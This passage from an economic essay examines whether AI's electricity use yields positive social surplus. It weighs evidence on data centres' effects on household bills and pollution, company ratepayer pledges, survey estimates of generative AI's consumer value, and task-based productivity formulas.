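Someone who wants a product more while enjoying it less might pay more for it over time, which would increase the value calculated by the formula. The trial did not test this because participants did not pay. Wanting something more than one likes it is also not the same as regretting it. There is some evidence of regret in teenagers' posts about the app Character.AI. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found 15 posts, about 5% of its sample, in which users described quitting and then coming back. One user in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) felt they had "turned against the person I want to be". People who write such posts already think they have a problem,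 so the posts cannot show how common regret is.

The surplus from such an app depends on which of the user's judgements counts. Suppose a user pays $10 a month, would pay up to $25 at the time, and later decides the app was worth nothing to her. Her consumer surplus is $15 a month by her first judgement and −$10 by her second. Economists usually accept the first, partly because then nobody else has to decide what is good for her. Ruan objects that an AI system can satisfy wants it helped create, so people's choices are not independent evidence of their welfare. She would measure value by how much something adds to people's lasting capacity to flourish, but she offers no formula, so countries could not yet use this standard to measure AI's benefits.

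### Research that pays off in twenty years

Economists discount future benefits, counting them for less than present ones. The British finance ministry, HM Treasury, long used a rate of 3.5% a year for the first 30 years and 3.0% for the next 45. At 3.5%, a benefit of $1 billion in twenty years counts as $1 billion divided by 1.035 to the power of 20, or about $503 million.

HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review* breaks the 3.5% discount rate into 0.5% for people's preference for having things sooner, 2% because future people will probably be richer and gain less from an extra pound, and 1% for the risk that a catastrophe prevents the benefit.

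Suppose an AI company uses electricity today on drug research with a one in ten chance of producing that $1 billion benefit. The research counts as about $50 million of surplus, or $74 million at a discount rate of 1.5%. The choice of rate can therefore determine whether the research justifies its electricity use. In its *Green Book Review 2025* (2025), HM Treasury promised an independent review of the rate to ensure "a fair view of the long-term benefits" of transformational investments. It revised its rates in October 2026, according to the software manual *HM Treasury Green Book Cost-Benefit Analysis Primitives*.

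Nadella wants AI's value to show up in ordinary statistics over the next five years. Drug research with a large expected surplus could fail that test just because its benefits would not appear in any country's statistics until the 2040s, and discounting does not solve this timing problem.

### Winners who could compensate the losers

Social surplus can be positive even if many people lose. According to the EPA's guidelines, analysts weigh gains and losses equally, no matter who gains or loses. A dollar of Microsoft's profit therefore offsets a dollar added to a pensioner's electricity bill.

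A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. The Kaldor-Hicks test is easier to pass because it requires only that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off, not that they actually do so. The EPA adds the condition that the losers could not have paid the winners to give up the change and still been as well off as they would be with it. Without this condition, a change and its reversal could both pass the test.

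In the worked example, the users and the company gain $2.8 billion and other people lose $0.1 billion. The winners could pay the losers in full and still be $2.7 billion ahead, so the service passes the Kaldor–Hicks test. It is a Pareto improvement only if someone actually compensates the losers. If the company paid the $0.1 billion, its producer surplus would fall to $0.7 billion, the neighbours would be no worse off than before, and social surplus would still be $2.7 billion.

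Social surplus alone may not win social permission, because a neighbour with a vote has little reason to care that the company could have compensated her if it did not. This is why Microsoft's promise to protect household electricity rates matters. The usual defence of the Kaldor–Hicks test is weaker for data centres than for other large projects. It holds that nearly every large project harms someone, and that people who lose from one will gain from others. But data centres cluster in a few places, so the same communities may lose repeatedly.

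### What Nadella means by surplus

In Nadella's LinkedIn clip of his June 2025 talk, he says "social surplus, economic surplus as measured by countries and communities". He could be using "economic surplus" to restate "social surplus", correct it or add a second condition. Economists often use "economic surplus" for consumer plus producer surplus, without subtracting external costs. In the worked example, economic surplus in that sense would be $2.8 billion and social surplus $2.7 billion. If pollution and other external costs came to $3 billion, economic surplus would still be $2.8 billion, but social surplus would be −$0.2 billion.

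Nadella has also used "surplus" more narrowly. In *Fireside chat with Satya Nadella, CEO of Microsoft*, he told the investor Elad Gil that good partnerships depend on making sure the partner is "getting economic surplus", meaning one company's gain from a deal. The words "as measured by countries" suggest another meaning, closer to GDP or productivity, since governments regularly publish those but not social surplus. His demand that AI's value show up in "real stats" also suggests this.

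Social surplus depends on whose gains and losses are counted. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) models a region whose service firms can use AI. Its measure of welfare includes the region's workers and the owners of those firms but excludes the AI supplier, so the region's payments for AI models count as losses. The choice of whom to include also changes the result of the worked example. Suppose that all the users live in one country, the company's owners in another, and the people who bear the external costs in a third. The users' country gains $2.0 billion, the owners' country gains $0.8 billion, and the third loses $0.1 billion unless taxes or jobs from the data centre make up for it. All three countries could measure correctly and still disagree about whether the service justified its electricity use.

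## Which costs of AI's electricity fall on other people

Premise 1 of Nadella's argument is that AI's use of scarce electricity imposes costs on other people. Economists have tried to measure two of these costs, higher electricity bills and pollution from power stations. Their estimates cover data centres as a whole, because nobody meters AI separately. The pollution estimates depend heavily on the cost assigned to each tonne of carbon dioxide. Researchers disagree about whether data centres have raised bills at all.

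### How a large customer can lower or raise other people's bills

Much of what a utility spends does not depend on how much electricity it sells. Suppose a utility spends $60 million a year on power lines and other fixed costs, and 4 cents on fuel for every kilowatt-hour (kWh). It sells 1 TWh a year, so its total cost is $100 million, and the regulator sets the rate at 10 cents per kWh to cover it. If a data centre then buys another 0.2 TWh a year and the existing equipment can serve it, the total cost rises only to $108 million. The utility can now spread its costs over 1.2 TWh, so the rate falls to 9 cents for everyone.

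If the data centre needs a new power station and line that cost $30 million a year, the total rises to $138 million and the rate to 11.5 cents. The data centre pays that rate like everyone else, so it covers $23 million of the $38 million it adds to the utility's costs. The other customers pay the remaining $15 million. With these figures, the data centre lowers other customers' bills if the new equipment costs less than $12 million a year and raises them if it costs more.

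Bills can also rise through the wholesale market, where many utilities buy their power. All the power stations running at a given time and place receive the same price, roughly the cost of the most expensive one needed. If the data centre's demand brings a costlier station into use and raises the price from 4 cents to 5, the existing customers pay $10 million more a year for the same electricity. This happens even if the data centre pays in full for its own power and connection.

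The $10 million is a transfer to the owners of power stations that were already running, while the $15 million pays for equipment that only the data centre needed. A household cannot tell the two apart on its bill, and either may lead it to stop tolerating the data centre.

### The evidence that data centres lowered rates

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimated that data centres lowered household electricity rates in the United States between 2015 and 2024. Simply comparing states could not establish this, because companies may prefer to build where they expect power to stay cheap. They therefore looked for something that had influenced where data centres were built but had no other effect on electricity prices, and chose the 1947 plan for the interstate highway system. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which usually run along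 the highways, so states with more miles of planned highway tended to gain more data centres.

This technique uses the highway plan as an instrumental variable. It works only if, after controlling for each state's population and economic output, the plan is connected with today's electricity prices only through data centres. On that assumption, Watten and colleagues found that 10% more data-centre capacity lowered household rates by about 0.4%. They calculated that data-centre growth from 2019 to 2024 had cut the average household's rate by 6%.

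The instrument is rather weak. Its first-stage F statistic, which measures how well it predicts the variable it stands in for, was 7.9, and economists usually want at least 10. Watten and colleagues also ran a test that remains valid with weak instruments, and it still ruled out a rise in rates. When they used only the years 2019 to 2024, the F statistic rose to 21.6 but the effect halved, which would make the 6% saving roughly 3%. They found no effect when they compared changes from one year to the next, and they suggest that the savings take time to arrive.

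The main estimate also compares only states within the same region. If data centres in Virginia raise the wholesale price across a market it shares with its neighbours, households in all those states pay more, and a comparison among them will miss most of the cost. Watten and colleagues did test for effects on neighbouring states, but the highway instrument was almost useless for this, with an F statistic of 0.7. Texas forms a region by itself in their analysis, so it contributes almost nothing to the main result, even though its data centres use more electricity than those of any state except Virginia.

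Watten and Blanford work at EPRI, a research institute funded largely by electricity companies, which gain when data centres buy more power. Their result is therefore worth checking, though their reasoning is conventional. In the same study, they argue that growth in demand should lower rates even when it requires new power stations. They put the wholesale price of power at about 4 cents per kWh and the cost of new gas-fired capacity at under 4 cents, even after the recent turbine shortage, compared with an average retail rate of 12 cents. They concede an important exception in a footnote. Where utilities buy power in a market without long-term contracts, a large rise in demand also raises what they pay every existing power station.

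The data end in 2024. Watten and colleagues warn that gas turbine backlogs, transformer shortages, tariffs on solar panels and stalled federal approvals for wind and solar could reverse the effect they found.

### Texas, where the growth is still to come

Over the ten years that Watten and colleagues studied, companies added 21.3 gigawatts of data-centre capacity across the contiguous United States. In Texas alone, they have announced projects totalling 38.9 gigawatts by 2030, of which about 8 gigawatts are already running. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) modelled how household bills would change if companies built all 371 of these projects.

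The study used a computer model to find the cheapest mix of new power stations, batteries and transmission lines that could serve the extra demand. It then calculated the resulting wholesale prices from May to October, when demand in Texas peaks. With 2023 weather, modeled household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kWh, or about $16 a month in that season for a home that uses 1,000 kWh a month. Higher wholesale prices accounted for 68% of the increase, and charges for new transmission lines accounted for the rest.

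The estimated increase ranged from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across five years of weather. It fell to 0.92 cents if companies could build gas-fired power stations beside the data centres, and rose to 1.87 cents if data centres did not share the cost of the new lines. Zhou and colleagues say these figures are not forecasts of actual bills. The model covers no winter months, and it assumes companies build everything they have announced, which they may not. Howland (2026), in *Midterms provide clarity on data center development*, quotes the chief executive of the power company Vistra, who believes speculative developers have inflated the queues for grid connections, especially in Texas.

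However, building fewer data centres would not reduce the cost to households proportionally. When Zhou and colleagues cut the announced demand by three quarters, the wholesale part of the increase fell only from 1.12 to 0.67 cents. In their model, almost any growth that requires new power stations pushes the market price towards the cost of building them, and every customer pays that price. Growth from electric cars or heat pumps would presumably have the same effect, so part of this cost would arise from growing demand even without AI.

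### PJM, where customers are already paying

PJM Interconnection runs the largest grid in the United States, serving 66 million people from New Jersey to Illinois. It holds auctions in which it pays the owners of power stations to be available in a later year, and it buys enough of this capacity to cover its forecast of peak demand, plus a reserve. Utilities pass the charges on to their customers. According to New Jersey's utility regulator in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), the price jumped from $28.92 per megawatt per day for the year beginning in June 2024 to $269.92 for the following year. It has been at least $325 in every auction since, and would have been higher without temporary price caps.

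The most detailed estimates of data centres' part in this come from Monitoring Analytics, the independent firm that monitors PJM's markets. Its *Market Monitor Report* (2026) attributes $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion cost of the latest auction to data centres, and $29.4 billion, or 46%, of the total cost of the last four auctions. The $6.3 billion is about $95 for each person in the region, although businesses will pay much of it.

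These charges have already reached the wholesale price. In the first half of 2026, wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per MWh, up by half from $76.16 a year earlier. Monitoring Analytics calculates that it would have cost $103.40 without data centres' effect on the auctions. The difference of $11 per MWh, or 1.1 cents per kWh, explains less than a third of the rise. Most of the rest came from higher energy prices, which were especially high in January. But as Utility Dive (2026) notes, the estimate excludes any effect of data centres on energy or transmission prices, so their full share is probably larger.

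Part of this money pays for data centres that may never be built. PJM buys capacity for forecast demand, so a project that a developer later abandons can raise the auction price as much as one that gets built. Howland's *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (2026) reports that by early November 2026, utilities had cut their forecasts of large new customers so far that a special purchase of capacity for data centres might shrink from 6,800 megawatts to 630. Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (2026) reports that later that month, the monitor and state advocates for ratepayers asked PJM to postpone its December auction until it had taken data centres out of the forecast. Otherwise, they said, consumers could pay billions of dollars unnecessarily.

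In *Full of Cold Air* (2026), Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the AI industry, blame PJM instead. They reconstructed the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimated that the model's errors will have cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells research to companies that build data centres, so it has an interest in this conclusion. The two explanations are compatible. When supply is tight, a small change in demand changes the price a lot, so either a better model or fewer data centres could have saved billions. For the same reason, the two estimates cannot be added together.

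The evidence from PJM and Texas is consistent with the finding that data centres lowered rates before 2025, but it suggests that the spare capacity that made this possible has run out in some places. Together, the studies support premise 1 on bills in tight regional markets since 2025, but not for data centres everywhere.

### What the pollution costs

*Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy* (Muller, 2026) estimates the harm from the air pollution and greenhouse gases that power stations emit to supply data centres. Economists call the monetary value of this harm gross external damages.

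1. He took the power capacity of about 2,800 operating data centres in 2025, allowed for cooling and other overheads, and assumed that they ran at 55% of capacity. This gave 251 TWh a year, between 5% and 6% of the electricity that the country generates.
2. He multiplied each data centre's electricity by the average emissions per MWh of the power stations in its part of the grid.
3. He used a model called AP4 to work out how much the emissions would raise the level of fine particles in the air of each county, and how many more people would die early as a result. He valued each death at about $10 million, a figure that the EPA has used, which comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks to their lives.
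4. He valued each tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190, an estimate from the Biden administration of the harm it will do through climate change.

The total cost was $24.6 billion a year, with $20.0 billion from greenhouse gases and $4.6 billion from local air pollution. At Muller's valuation, the air pollution cost corresponds to roughly 450 early deaths a year. If data centres ran at 75% of capacity, the total would be $33.6 billion.

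The choice of carbon price matters more than any other assumption. At $190 a tonne, climate damages of $20.0 billion imply about 105 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. Using an earlier Biden administration estimate of about $50 a tonne reduces the climate damages to $5.3 billion and the total to $9.9 billion. Giving no weight to climate change would still leave $4.6 billion in damages from local pollution, or about $18 per MWh.

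With the $190 price, the damages average $101 per MWh, while American businesses pay about $134 per MWh for electricity. In six of the ten states with the largest damages, the damage per MWh exceeds the price of electricity. In Iowa, for example, the damage is $152 and the price is $110.

Muller also compared the damages with the output of each state's data-processing and hosting industry. The damages come to 5% of the industry's output nationally but exceed it in two states.

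| State | Electricity used (TWh) | Damages ($ million) | Industry output ($ million) | Damages as a multiple of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Dakota | 6.5 | 665 | 121 | 5.51 |
| Wyoming | 2.2 | 244 | 114 | 2.15 |
| Iowa | 9.5 | 1,440 | 1,904 | 0.76 |
| Virginia | 46.4 | 4,290 | 13,952 | 0.31 |
| All states | 251 | 24,600 | 544,148 | 0.05 |

North Dakota bears only part of the five dollars in damages that Muller attributes to it for every dollar it makes from data centres, because climate damage falls on the whole world and fine particles drift across state lines. Muller assigns damages to the state where the data centre stands, but output is counted where companies record it. California has 37% of the industry's output and 2% of its damages, presumably because much of the industry's best-paid work is there while many of its computers are elsewhere. The output figures are also a year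 older than the damage figures.

Some of Muller's other choices could make the total too high or too low. He averages emissions across all power plants, including nuclear plants and wind farms that would run with or without data centres. If gas and coal plants supply most of the additional power, the true damages are larger. But he gives companies no credit for clean power they pay others to build, and he does not subtract what power stations already pay for pollution permits. His total also includes cryptocurrency mines, which cause a quarter of the damages.

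Muller assumes that AI accounts for 15% of data centres' electricity, which would make it responsible for about 38 TWh and $3.7 billion in damages. He considers those damages small compared with AI's possible contribution to GDP. But planned facilities would use another 210 TWh and increase the damages from all data centres by $20.8 billion, or 85%.

### Whether paying in full would settle the matter

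Nobody asks the owner of a heated swimming pool or a games console to justify its electricity, because she pays for it. Paying shows that the power is worth at least its price to her. If that price covers every cost, an official doesn't need to judge whether her games are worth the power, and would probably judge less accurately than she does. Likewise, if AI companies paid the full cost of their power, their continued use of it would show that the benefit was larger than the cost, and no one would need to ask Nadella's question.

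This objection is strong because it does not depend on AI being useful. One reply is that the price of electricity leaves out the cost of pollution, and Muller's figures suggest that including it would raise the price by about 75% for the average data centre. But the console's electricity pollutes too, and a kWh in Iowa does the same harm whatever it powers. The reply therefore supports charging all electricity users for pollution, which would make AI companies pay without anyone having to judge AI.

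Another reply is that regulated rates can undercharge a data centre. A utility normally charges its customers the average cost of its system, so a newcomer that is unusually expensive to serve pays less than the cost of serving it. The data centre in the example above paid 11.5 cents per kWh for power that cost the utility 19 cents to supply. Few other customers are large enough for their underpayment to matter, and regulators can correct the problem by setting a special rate for data centres.

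The most distinctive problem is that the grid expands slowly. High prices usually attract new suppliers, which brings prices back down, but the New Jersey investigation found that investors in PJM hesitate to build power stations because they do not know how many data centres will appear or how PJM will change its rules. For the year beginning in June 2027, PJM bought 6,517 megawatts less capacity than it needed to meet its reliability standard, and it blamed the surge in data centres and disrupted supply chains. Its reserve will be 14.4% of peak demand instead of 20%. All customers bear the higher risk of blackouts, and no customer's bill reflects the risk its own demand adds. Console owners could in principle cause the same problem, but they buy their machines gradually and all over the country, whereas a single data centre can need as much power as a city within a few years.

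Each of these replies points to a cost that AI companies do not pay, but the companies could meet that obligation by paying, so none of the replies shows that AI has a special obligation to be beneficial. The objection is therefore right that the duty in Nadella's argument ends once the companies have paid in full. They have not yet done so, and the main unpaid costs are pollution and the strain on grid reliability.

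The objection is much weaker against the prediction that AI will lose access to electricity. A full price does not include compensation to other buyers when the market price rises, and no one expects console owners to pay such compensation. An AI company could therefore pay every cost that an economist would charge it and still leave households with higher bills, and those households could vote against data centres for that reason alone.

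### The promises to pay

Some AI companies have promised more than an economist would ask of them. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to protect household rates and said it would ask regulators to set its own rates accordingly. In February Anthropic promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need and to cover the price increases their demand causes for other customers. In March seven large technology companies, including Microsoft, signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, agreeing to supply or pay for the new generation and grid upgrades their data centres require.

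Anthropic's promise covers increases in wholesale electricity prices, where Zhou and colleagues found most of the cost to households. Keeping the promise requires an estimate of how much one company's demand has raised the price. Compensation would be zero based on Watten and colleagues' results, but more than a cent per kWh based on the modelling of Texas. Unless an independent body chooses the method, the company will largely decide how much it owes.

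The market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, has said that technology companies cannot meet their pledge in PJM under the current rules (Howland, *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*, 2026). Data centres' demand goes into the same auction as everyone else's, and when it raises the price, every customer pays that price. The monitor wants data centres to bring their own power stations or buy capacity in a separate auction with 15-year contracts. A group of Joint Consumer Advocates similarly argued to PJM in 2026 that it is unfair to charge suppliers that serve no data centres for costs that data centres cause. Even if PJM agreed, the auctions it has already held would stand. The monitor called their effect "significant and irreversible", according to Utility Dive.

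States can use a large-load tariff to make companies pay, rather than rely on their goodwill. The tariff usually requires very large customers to sign a long contract and pay a minimum bill whether or not they use the power. Watten and colleagues name Kansas, Michigan and Delaware among the states that have sought such commitments. In the earlier example, a tariff that charged the data centre the full $38 million it adds to costs would keep other customers' price at 10 cents. The minimum bill would cover most of the $30 million for the new equipment if the data centre closed early or never reached its planned size.

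These tariffs govern what a utility charges but have little effect on the market where it buys its power. Industrial Info Resources' *Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs* describes the pressure on state commissions to write tariffs that stop other customers from subsidising data centres. But in the model of Texas, making data centres share the cost of new lines lowers the increase in household costs only from 1.87 to 1.64 cents, because the rest of the increase comes mostly from wholesale prices. Building gas-fired power stations beside the data centres lowers it much further, to 0.92 cents. However, these would burn more gas near the data centres' neighbours, and a promise to protect ratepayers does not cover the resulting harm.

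These promises cover only costs, and none commits a company to producing anything of value with its electricity. A company that kept them fully would leave its neighbours' bills the same as without the data centre. If Nadella is right that the public tolerates AI's electricity use only in return for a visible benefit, people could still refuse it. But they may ask for nothing beyond these promises if they treat data centres as they treat games consoles.

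## Measuring what AI is worth to its users

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* estimates that in July 2026 generative AI was giving Americans about $183 billion a year in consumer surplus. Generative AI means tools that produce text, images or video on request, such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot. The estimate comes from asking users whether they would give up AI for a month in return for money. It is relevant to Nadella's claim that countries can measure AI's benefits, but it covers only the users' part of social surplus.

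### Why free services barely appear in GDP

GDP counts goods at their price, so a $20 subscription adds $20 whether the subscriber would have paid $25 or $500, and a free chatbot adds nothing directly. In *Competition in Generative AI*, Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026) studied card payments by 174 million American consumers and found that only 2.9% were paying for one of the four largest AI services in April 2026. By late 2025, 56% of adults under 65 were using generative AI, so payments are very weak evidence of what most users gain.

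The economists behind the Stanford estimate have proposed a supplement to GDP called GDP-B (the B stands for benefits), which adds the consumer surplus from new and free goods. Collis calculates in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI* that including Facebook alone would have raised American growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year between 2004 and 2017.

The researchers measure the surplus from something free by estimating users' willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up something they already have. For a paid subscription, this payment is already net of the price, because anyone who gives up the subscription also stops paying for it. The chatbot user in the earlier example, who pays $20 a month for something worth $30 to her, should therefore give it up for anything over $10.

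### From one question to $172 billion

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, explain the method and apply it to a survey from March 2026.

1. They recruited 2,000 American adults who had used generative AI, through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They set quotas for age, gender and ethnicity and kept 1,908 responses after checking their quality.
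2. They asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools for a month, starting the next morning, in exchange for a sum of money. A computer picked the sum at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500, and each person saw only one.
3. They fitted a smooth curve, called a logit, to the yes and no answers. It gives the share of users who would keep AI at any offer.
4. They measured the area under the curve between $0 and $500, which is the average value of a month of AI to a user.
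5. They multiplied this average by the number of users and by 12 months.

The curve in step 3 can be written as

Share who keep AI when offered p dollars = 1 / (1 + (p / m)^b)

Here m is the median, the offer that half of users would refuse, and b determines how quickly refusals fall as offers rise. The study's median of $11.48 and mean of $124.50 imply that b is about 0.41, which gives the following shares.

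| Offer for one month without AI | Users who would refuse it |
|---|---|
| $1 | 73% |
| $10 | 51% |
| $20 | 44% |
| $50 | 35% |
| $100 | 29% |
| $200 | 24% |
| $500 | 18% |

The area equals the average because each dollar of value counts only for the users who value AI at least that much. About 29% of users value a month of AI at more than $100, so the hundredth dollar adds 29 cents to the average. Adding the contributions of all 500 dollars gives $124.50.

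The totals for the two surveys in the study are:

- 2025: $98.00 × 98.78 million users × 12 months ≈ $116 billion
- March 2026: $124.50 × 115.33 million users × 12 months ≈ $172 billion

The number of users comes from separate surveys of AI use by Bick and colleagues, combined with the census count of adults aged 18 to 64. This leaves out users aged 65 and over, so the total is too low.

The $183 billion comes from a third survey, in July 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that the average value per user fell slightly after March, so all the growth in total value since then came from new users. If the average is at most $124.50 a month, a total of $183 billion a year requires at least 122 million users.

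### Doubts about the growth rate

The Stanford page reports that the surplus grew by 58% between July 2025 and July 2026, but the 2025 starting point is doubtful. Brynjolfsson and colleagues date the 2025 survey to July but combine it with a usage rate of 48%, which Bick and colleagues found in February. By August the rate was 55%. Using the later rate raises the 2025 total to $133 billion and cuts the growth to 38%.

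The 2025 average value per user is also hard to compare with later averages. Collis's slides give the same average of $98 but date the survey to the end of 2024 and list offers only up to $400. Joining the seven points on his slide with straight lines gives an area under the curve of almost exactly $98. If the 2025 estimate comes from this survey, it leaves out any value above $400, while the March 2026 average includes value up to $500. Stopping the 2026 curve at $400 would lower its average to about $106, so the value per user would have risen by about 8%, not the 27% in the study.

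The median rose from $3.39 in 2025 to $11.48. It does not depend on the highest offer, so it is better evidence that AI became more valuable to its users. The study's text also gives $2.27 for 2025, but its table gives $3.39. The table is probably right, since Collis's slides show that 50.6% of users would have refused $3.

### Who receives the surplus

Users would need an average of $124.50 to give up AI for a month, but half would do it for $11.48 or less. The average is higher because a minority of users value AI very highly. On the fitted curve, the 29% who value it at more than $100 a month receive about nine tenths of the surplus.

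Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that how often people use AI predicts its value to them better than anything else. With other characteristics held constant, the median value was $36.90 a month higher for regular users than for infrequent ones. It was also $9.10 higher for people who used AI at work and $9.40 higher for men than for women. A college degree made no clear difference, and neither did income after accounting for how people used AI. However, Egan and colleagues found that consumers earning more than $200,000 a year were 1.7 times as likely to pay for their own plan as those earning under $50,000.

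The gap between the mean and the median matters for social permission because each voter has one vote, however much she values AI. The median gain of $11.48 a month is less than the $16 a month by which a typical Texas household's summer bills rise in Zhou and colleagues' model if companies build every announced data centre. For a household with one typical user, the higher bill would outweigh the benefit of AI, and the 44% of working-age adults who did not use generative AI would get no direct benefit. Larger gains for heavy users could double the total surplus without changing this.

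### How far to trust the answers

Nobody in these surveys lost access to AI or received the money. Their answers may understate what AI is worth to them, even though people in surveys about buying things often overstate what they would pay. Collis reports that people who faced a real choice about Facebook wanted 3.5 times as much to give it up as people who answered a hypothetical question. Multiplying the AI estimate by 3.5 would be rash, because leaving Facebook means losing touch with people and giving up a chatbot usually doesn't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave it to future research to check their estimate against real choices.

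The sample probably includes too many enthusiasts. People who take paid online surveys are likely to be more comfortable with new software than most, and 56% of this sample had at least a bachelor's degree, well above the national share. About a quarter reported having a paid AI plan, whereas card payments suggest that only about one user in twenty pays. Much of this gap may come from employer-paid plans, which the survey counted and the card data left out. But if the sample also contains too many frequent users, the average is too high.

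The $500 limit affects the total more than anything else in the method. With a top offer of $200, the March curve would give a mean of about $64 and a total of roughly $90 billion. If the 12% of respondents who refused $500 would have accepted $1,000 on average, the mean would rise by $60 and the total would be about $255 billion. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore call their limit conservative. However, the fitted curve predicts that 18% of users would refuse $500, when only 12% did, so below the limit it probably overstates how much AI is worth to its keenest users.

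Asking about one month may also lower the estimate. A user can put off some tasks for a month but not for a year, so she may lose more from a year without AI than from twelve separate months without it. Over a year, though, she might find other ways to do the work.

The survey counts dependence as extra surplus, because an office worker who can no longer write a report without AI would want more money to give it up than one who still can. The results also exclude any later regret, as with the companion apps discussed earlier, because users give only their current judgement. The researchers list addiction and the loss of expertise among the effects they did not measure.

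Competition can also inflate the answers, because the question asks one person to give up AI while everyone else keeps it. A job applicant might refuse $200 because she would be competing against people who still had AI, but she might lose much less if they all gave it up. The two insurers' AI sales tool had the same problem. Almost half of the respondents used AI at work, where such competition is common.

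The survey measures a worker's own gain from finishing a task sooner, but not any gain to her employer, AI companies' gains, or any external costs.

### What the companies keep

Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the first published estimate from this research, $97 billion for 2024. Collis and Brynjolfsson compare that estimate with about $7 billion of American revenue from generative AI at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. In their 2026 study, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare the $172 billion with worldwide revenue of $14.2 billion and conclude that users capture most of the gains.

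They describe the $14.2 billion as revenue from consumers only, but it is a forecast by the market research firm Gartner (2025) of all spending on generative AI models, including spending by organisations. It is also badly out of date. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $10 billion at OpenAI and about $17 billion at Anthropic. Although the two companies have calculated revenue differently, their combined sales in those three months were nearly double Gartner's forecast for the whole of 2025 and close to the $28.3 billion that Gartner (2026) expected for the whole market in 2026.

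Much of this revenue comes from businesses, whose gains the survey does not measure. According to Egan and colleagues, consumers provided about 60% of OpenAI's revenue at the beginning of 2026 and about 20% of Anthropic's. If those shares still held in the third quarter, the two companies' combined consumer sales were running at about $38 billion a year worldwide. The American consumer surplus of $183 billion is almost five times as large. That ratio is much lower than the twelve to one in the 2026 study, and including Google's and Microsoft's sales would lower it further.

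AI companies keep only what remains of their revenue after costs. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss that quarter, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI remains far from profitable. These losses suggest that the companies' owners have so far kept little of AI's value, though they don't prove that producer surplus is negative, because the companies also spend heavily on future models.

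This would fit an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises his finding that innovators in American business after the Second World War kept about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. He estimated that an innovator captures about 7% of the value in the first year, and that this profit then shrinks by 20% a year as patents expire and rivals copy the idea or improve on it. If an innovation is worth $100 a year to society indefinitely, the innovator makes $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and $4.48 in the third. If the profits and the value to society are both discounted at 9% a year, a rate chosen here because it reproduces his result, the profits come to about 2.2% of the value.

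Nordhaus counted only profits above the normal return on investment, so his 2.2% is not comparable with AI companies' revenue. It is also an average across very different industries. NBER's summary contrasts drug companies, whose strong patents let them keep a large share of the value they create, with weather forecasting, where nobody can keep a large share because the knowledge is public.

AI so far looks closer to the average than to the drug industry. *Jason Furman on AI contestability* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) quotes Furman's argument that users can switch AI services easily, which forces companies to pass on their gains. A million tokens from a model as good as GPT-4 cost $20 in late 2022 and $0.40 by the time he wrote, while the standard subscription stayed at $20 a month as the models improved. Egan and colleagues found that only 20% to 45% of paying customers stay with a major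 AI provider for a year. They expect consumers to keep a large share of the surplus unless one company builds a model that its rivals cannot match.

That exception could matter a great deal, because a lead that lasted for years would let a company raise its prices. Higher prices would do more harm to countries that buy their AI from abroad. Athey and Scott Morton, in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model AI as an input that a country imports. Firms that adopt it cut their costs, but they also displace workers and pay fees to foreign suppliers. The higher those fees, the less of AI's value stays in the country, even if its citizens use AI as much as Americans do.

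## Measuring what AI adds to output

The $183 billion estimate leaves out what employers gain when AI helps their staff produce more. Economists look for that gain in output and productivity, the "real stats" where Nadella wants AI's value to appear. Workplace experiments usually find gains of 15% to 30% on particular tasks. National figures show a small effect at most, and economists disagree about whether they show any.

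### From one task to the whole economy

A saving on one task shrinks a great deal on its way to the national figures. In 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), calculated how much is left using a formula that other economists have since adopted. It estimates the gain in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per combined unit of labour and capital. As set out in the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, it multiplies four numbers:

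Gain in TFP = share of GDP from tasks AI could do × share of those tasks where using AI pays × labour's share of their cost × share of labour cost saved

Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year, a little less than the American one.

1. AI could help with tasks that produce 30% of GDP, or $9 trillion.
2. Firms find it worth using in 40% of those tasks, or $3.6 trillion.
3. Labour makes up 60% of the cost of that work, or $2.16 trillion.
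4. AI cuts the labour cost by 25%, which saves $540 billion.

The saving is 1.8% of GDP. Spread over ten years, it would add less than 0.2 percentage points to annual growth, which few people would notice.

The formula is based on Hulten's theorem, under which a saving in one part of the economy raises total productivity in proportion to that part's size. This is an approximation that works best for small changes. The formula also assumes that people whose time AI frees will do something equally valuable with it. If they find only low-paid work or none, as in the earlier example of an employer that replaces its staff, society gains less than $540 billion.

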